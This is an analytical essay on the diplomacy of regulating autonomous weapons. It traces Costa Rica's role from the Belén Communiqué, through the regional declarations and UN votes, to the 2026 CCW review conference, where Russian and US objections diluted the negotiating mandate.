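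The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions has had a similar problem. Russia, Ukraine and the United States have not joined it. Russia and Ukraine have fired the weapons at each other since 2022, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023. Lithuania left the treaty in March 2025. That year, Costa Rica said it was deeply concerned about such withdrawals because they weaken the protection of civilians and threaten to make banned weapons normal again.

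The 2017 nuclear ban treaty shows the limits most clearly, since no nuclear-armed state has joined it or given up a warhead because of it. Its supporters expected to establish the norm before weapons were eliminated. *La promoción del desarme por Costa Rica* (Zamora Zumbado, 2025) quotes Manuel González, then foreign minister, telling the opening session that prohibiting a weapon had always come before eliminating it.

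Autonomous weapons could be cheap and easy to copy, like landmines, so a treaty might shrink the market by deterring manufacturers and buyers. But the largest militaries may come to rely on them as they rely on nuclear weapons, and would then resist stigma more. A treaty could still give its members a common definition, keep the worst systems out of their arsenals and complicate joint operations with states that use them. It could not stop Russia or the United States from fielding such weapons, and members that felt threatened might leave. These benefits are modest, but the consensus talks had included the great powers and produced no treaty.

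### Why Costa Rica claims a say

Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and later wrote the abolition into its constitution. It then specialised in disarmament diplomacy. With Argentina, Australia, Finland, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom, it co-authored the UN resolution that sought an arms trade treaty, according to The Tico Times' *Costa Rica's foreign minister speaks at UN summit on arms trade*. The resulting treaty regulates international transfers of conventional weapons. Maritza Chan Valverde (2026), by then the foreign ministry's head of disarmament, told the parties' annual conference that the treaty had 118 parties by August 2026. Membership remained low in Asia and Oceania.

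Costa Rica also chaired the negotiations on the nuclear ban. Its ambassador in Geneva, Elayne Whyte Gómez, led more than 220 formal and informal sessions before 122 states voted for the treaty in July 2017. Zamora Zumbado lists Guillermet Fernández, then director general of foreign policy, and Chan among the diplomats who supported her. Both had therefore helped produce a treaty over the objections of the strongest military powers before they presented the Belén Communiqué.

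According to Zamora Zumbado, Costa Rica has taken an active part in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons since 2016, and in 2019 it got important language into the expert group's mandate that was meant to move the group towards a set of rules. Costa Rican diplomats have continued to call for rules since the Belén conference. Ana Ávila (2025) told the UN Disarmament Commission that her country rejected the logic of nuclear deterrence and wanted binding instruments to ensure meaningful human control over emerging technologies. Pizarro Campos made a similar call for human control the following year.

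A sceptic would say that Costa Rica gives up nothing by backing a treaty, because it has no army to disarm. It also gets security help from the United States, which resists a treaty. McLoud (2023) reported in *Defense and Public Security Leaders Gather in Costa Rica* that the head of US Southern Command announced a $13.7 million donation of security assistance to the country about two weeks before the Belén conference. This suggests that a country can more easily do without an army when a powerful one helps with its security, though it doesn't refute anything Costa Rica says about autonomous weapons.

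Costa Rica does have armed police, and UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, has reviewed how the country manages its arms and ammunition. Campaigners want new rules to cover policing as well as war, and a treaty that did so would restrict what Costa Rica's own forces could buy.

Gioconda Úbeda, another diplomat on the 2017 team, thought it clever of other states to ask Costa Rica to preside, because a country without an army had credibility and more room to manoeuvre. Zamora Zumbado, herself a Costa Rican diplomat, largely agrees and writes of the country's "moral authority". But she warns that Costa Rica could waste this advantage if it has too few staff and depends on individuals who then move to other posts.

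Both women have reasons to think well of their own foreign service, but Úbeda's point is plausible for a country that chairs or hosts talks, since other delegations know it has no weapons programme to protect. That helps less in persuading a defence ministry that fears losing a war without autonomous weapons. Costa Rica cannot answer that fear from experience, so its best arguments here have to come from people who know how armies fight.

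## What followed Belén, 2023 to 2026

Within fourteen months of the Belén conference, governments held similar meetings in the Caribbean, Asia, West Africa and Europe, and the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons. Costa Rica had a documented part in some of this, but it is unclear whether the rest resulted from Belén. Red Cross officials and campaigners spoke at several of the meetings, and they may have done as much as Costa Rica to spread the idea.

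### The later declarations

Leaders at the Ibero-American summit of March 2023 said that their statement echoed Belén. It is less clear how several other texts from that year relate to it. *Regulating autonomous weapons* (Orr, 2023) mentions a resolution of the Organization of American States (OAS), a communiqué from the Central American Integration System (SICA) and a resolution from the Central American Parliament (PARLACEN). Sophie Orr, the Red Cross's regional director for the Americas, praised them together with the Belén Communiqué as signs that the region was taking the humanitarian, legal and ethical concerns seriously.

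The texts on her list date from the same year and cover the same subject, but that doesn't show that any of them drew on Belén. Costa Rica belongs to SICA, so a connection there is likely, but it doesn't belong to PARLACEN. The OAS includes the United States, which had attended Belén only as an observer.

The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) produced a more detailed text. On 6 September 2023, after a two-day conference in Port of Spain, its members committed to work for a treaty with two bans, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference* (2023). One would cover unpredictable or uncontrollable weapons that can use force without meaningful human control, and the other weapons designed or used to attack people. The treaty would regulate all other autonomous weapons. The Red Cross president had asked for much the same bans in Belén, but the states there left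 them out of their text.

The Caribbean governments also raised dangers that had little to do with war between states. They worried about criminals and terrorists getting autonomous weapons, and about the weapons' effects on policing and borders. For a small island state, a gang with a cheap autonomous drone is a more realistic threat than a foreign army. The governments also wanted states to address discrimination by race, nationality, class, religion and other status. CARICOM's agency for crime and security hosted the conference, which probably explains some of these concerns.

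Trinidad and Tobago, where the conference took place, had taken part in Belén. So had Soka Gakkai International, which worked with Stop Killer Robots to help organise the conference and its declaration. The campaign's account quotes the declaration at some length but doesn't mention Belén, so the documented link between the two meetings is their shared participants.

In December 2023 the Philippines hosted a meeting of Indo-Pacific governments in Manila. In April 2024 members of the West African bloc ECOWAS met in Freetown, Sierra Leone, and called for a binding treaty. At the end of that month Austria held a worldwide conference in Vienna, "Humanity at the Crossroads". Austria closed it with a summary in the chair's name, so governments did not have to agree on a text. The Philippines, Austria and Nigeria, an ECOWAS member, had all sent observers to Belén. But the Philippines wanted a treaty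 before it went there, and it might well have held the Manila meeting anyway.

| Text or meeting | Who was behind it | What it sought | Link to Belén |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibero-American statement, March 2023 | 22 governments | A binding treaty | Explicit: the leaders said they echoed Belén |
| OAS, SICA and PARLACEN texts, 2023 | Regional bodies in the Americas | Action on humanitarian, legal and ethical concerns | Same year, some shared members |
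| CARICOM declaration, September 2023 | Caribbean governments | A treaty with two specific bans, and regulations | Shared participants and partners |
| Manila meeting, December 2023 | The Philippines | Discussion among Indo-Pacific states | The host observed Belén |
| Freetown conference, April 2024 | ECOWAS members | A binding treaty | Nigeria observed Belén |
| Vienna conference, April 2024 | Austria | Momentum for international rules | The host observed Belén |

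### Guillermet Fernández in Geneva

In the same month as the CARICOM declaration, Guillermet Fernández presented his credentials to Tatiana Valovaya, the head of the UN's Geneva office, according to UN Geneva. He was now based in the city where the CCW's parties meet, but Costa Rica's ambassador there deals with every UN body in the city, and weapons are a small part of the job. International Gender Champions, a network of senior officials, lists him as a member and says he has pledged to take part in at least four events on gender a year.

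People other than Guillermet Fernández gave most of Costa Rica's known speeches on autonomous weapons in these years. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* (2024) lists a woman as the country's speaker at the CCW's annual meeting that November. Ávila and Pizarro Campos spoke in New York. In August 2026 Chan Valverde, the ministry's head of disarmament, was in Geneva for the arms trade treaty's conference five days before the expert group on autonomous weapons began its last session there. Guillermet Fernández may have helped write or approve his mission's CCW statements, as ambassadors often do, but any remarks of his own on the subject are not well known.

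Mario Zamora had replaced Guillermet Fernández as head of the mission by November 2026, when the CCW's parties met to decide whether to negotiate.

### The votes in New York

Costa Rica had promised to join Austria and Mexico in bringing a resolution to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. On 22 December 2023, 152 states voted for resolution 78/241 and 4 voted against it, with 11 abstentions. The preamble acknowledges the regional conference in Belén as one of the meetings that had contributed to the debate.

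The states made a modest request, asking the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on autonomous weapons, including on the role of humans in the use of force, and to invite views from the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry. The result was the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). Costa Rica contributed to three of the replies: its own, one from all 22 members of the Ibero-American summit, and one from a group of 14 states. That group included the Philippines and Sierra Leone, so the hosts of the Belén, Manila and Freetown meetings were by then writing to the UN together. FUNPADEM, which had run the Belén conference with the government, submitted a joint paper with other organisations.

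States wrote in their replies that human control should mean that a person has enough information about the weapon and its surroundings to obey the law. The person should also be able to limit the weapon's targets, the area and duration of its use, and the scale of the attack, and to switch the weapon off. At least one government objected that no single standard would suit every weapon.

States also disagreed about which weapons a treaty should cover. Several wanted to exempt certain air and missile defences, which armies have used for decades and which run on predictable algorithms. There was still no agreed definition of autonomous weapons, but several states thought negotiations could begin without an exact one.

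In December 2024, 166 states voted for the Assembly's second resolution, which set up informal consultations in New York. The consultations opened on 12 May 2025. Maritza Chan, who had presented the Belén Communiqué with Guillermet Fernández, spoke at the opening as chair of the Assembly's disarmament committee, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). The agenda covered security, technology and ethics as well as the law of war. States that had never joined the CCW could also take part, which was an obvious benefit for the Caribbean.

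In its statement that day, Stop Killer Robots (2025) called the consultations a turning point. The coalition thanked the Latin American, Caribbean and West African states for their declarations and said that more than 120 states now publicly supported a treaty. It asked for a bolder resolution that would set the goal of negotiating a treaty in 2026.

The draft of the next resolution, which the United Nations published in autumn 2025, was more cautious. In it, states returned the question to Geneva, calling on the CCW's parties to finish their work on the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". In November 2025, 156 states voted for the draft in committee and 5 voted against. The five included Russia and the United States, although the United States had supported the 2023 resolution.

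In October 2026, a month before the review conference, 163 states voted in the same committee for a resolution that addressed binding rules. Such a vote commits a government to very little, and far fewer states were willing to press for negotiations in Geneva.

### The last session of the expert group

Since 2024 the Geneva expert group had worked under a mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". In practice this meant drafting possible contents for a treaty without committing to one. The *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), from a group of states, called the draft coherent, well structured and a sufficient basis for fulfilling the expert group's mandate.

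The experts spent another year on it. Mexico was still asking for stronger safeguards three days before they finished, according to the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026), an automatic transcript. Its delegate wanted armies to test autonomous weapons in conditions as unpredictable as real combat, partly because of the risk of algorithmic bias. The delegate also welcomed language on making the weapons predictable, explainable and traceable.

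Early on Saturday 5 September 2026, the group adopted its report by consensus. India said that states had agreed on a working description of autonomous weapons for the first time, and on elements built around two tiers, prohibitions and regulations, as the Belén states had wanted. Ireland had hoped for more but thought there was enough to start negotiating. The United States, by contrast, valued the report for its account of how existing law applies.

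### Where the Belén states stood

The following week, delegates met to prepare the review conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026), another automatic transcript, shows how far the region's states had moved from a shared position.

Panama's delegate was the bluntest, saying that a sixth protocol with prohibitions and restrictions was the only adequate response and complaining that some states were using consensus as a veto. Panama also pointed to Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties call a special conference on a new protocol. This would allow talks to open even if some states refused, though adopting the protocol would probably still require consensus.

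Brazil wanted a mandate to negotiate and strongly preferred a binding protocol. A week earlier it had spoken for 47 states that wanted to use the experts' report as a basis for negotiations. Mexico asked for a binding framework with prohibitions and regulations. Cuba wanted to ban fully autonomous weapons and regulate semi-autonomous ones, and thought humanitarian law alone could not guarantee meaningful human control.

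Argentina and Peru, which had both taken part in the Belén conference, were more careful. Argentina wanted more ambition and clear rules, but did not say that the rules should be binding. Peru praised the experts' report and promised to take part constructively in deciding the next steps. These were five-minute speeches, so what they left out is weak evidence of either country's position. Peru also had a reason to sound neutral, because its ambassador was about to chair the committee that would handle new protocols and autonomous weapons.

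Costa Rica did not speak in this debate, but nothing suggests that its new government had dropped the demands for a binding treaty and verifiable human control. At the UN Disarmament Commission in April, Costa Rica had also backed "responsibility by design", the idea that states should build human responsibility into military systems from the start.

### The review conference

The conference opened on Monday 16 November. Russia immediately objected to the participation of observers, especially the European Union, and delegates had to carry on informally because they could not adopt an agenda, according to Teletica's *Países abren la vía a un pacto de regulación mundial* (2026), an AFP report. Russia had given some warning in September, when it accepted the rules for the preparatory meeting only on condition that observers stuck to their specialities and accused no one.

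António Guterres urged the delegates by video to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for 'killer robots'* (2026). OPB's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reported that the United States, Russia and Israel were resisting such an instrument. By Thursday, observers had counted 98 countries in favour of a treaty, according to ABC Color's *Casi un centenar de países muestran su apoyo a un tratado* (2026). That was about three quarters of the CCW's 128 parties.

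Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives the most detailed account of what happened to the text. Magnus Løvold writes for Lex International, an organisation that favours new rules, and he is openly annoyed by the result, but his chronology is precise:

- Early in the week, most states supported a plan to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen wanted to finish in one year.
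- By Thursday evening, the main parts were in square brackets. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
- On Friday afternoon, delegates saw a proposal for a "framework protocol", which would mostly specify and codify existing law. Nobody seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
- During the night, this shrank to "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
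- At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, the text was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Russia reportedly objected to both expressions that were deleted in the last hour and a half. Its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow allowing negotiations of any kind. Shortly before midnight, delegates had gathered around him during what was supposed to be a short break, and fifteen of them later went to talk quietly on a staircase. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told reporters that some countries had the power and others had the majority.

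Løvold also blames the United States, for weakening the text earlier in the week and in the September report. That is plausible, since Teletica also names the country as an opponent of a binding treaty. But the final changes he describes in detail were concessions to Russia, and Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, blames only Russia for the failure to open formal negotiations.

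### Progress or an empty agreement

The conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thoni, presented the result as progress. He said states had agreed to start elaborating an international instrument and would do so over the next two years. He acknowledged that some countries had refused to accept the word "negotiate". He expected the talks to settle which weapons states could prohibit under humanitarian law and which they could only regulate.

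Campaigners thought he was making the best of a defeat. Stop Killer Robots said that the diluted mandate did not really open the way to a binding treaty. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch called the outcome disappointing, given how fast the technology was advancing. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called it "an empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years.

The 3:30 a.m. fight over the word "elaborate" probably mattered less than it seemed to at the time. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, in a resolution that Russia itself had sponsored, and the Assembly adopted the convention five years later. The word was harmless there because the resolution specified a convention. The term used in Geneva is "instrument", which could mean a protocol, a political declaration or a mixture of the two.

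Thoni is right that this goes a little beyond the old mandate. The experts had to produce elements of an instrument, and states must now try to produce the instrument itself. But the consensus rule still applies, so Russia or the United States could stop a binding text. The mandate's wording also doesn't support Thoni's hope that the talks will sort weapons into prohibited and regulated ones, since states removed the reference to prohibitions and restrictions to get Russia's agreement. On balance, the campaigners' argument is stronger. Supporters can expect at most a protocol in 2028 from this process, and only if the governments that refused to negotiate one in November change their minds.
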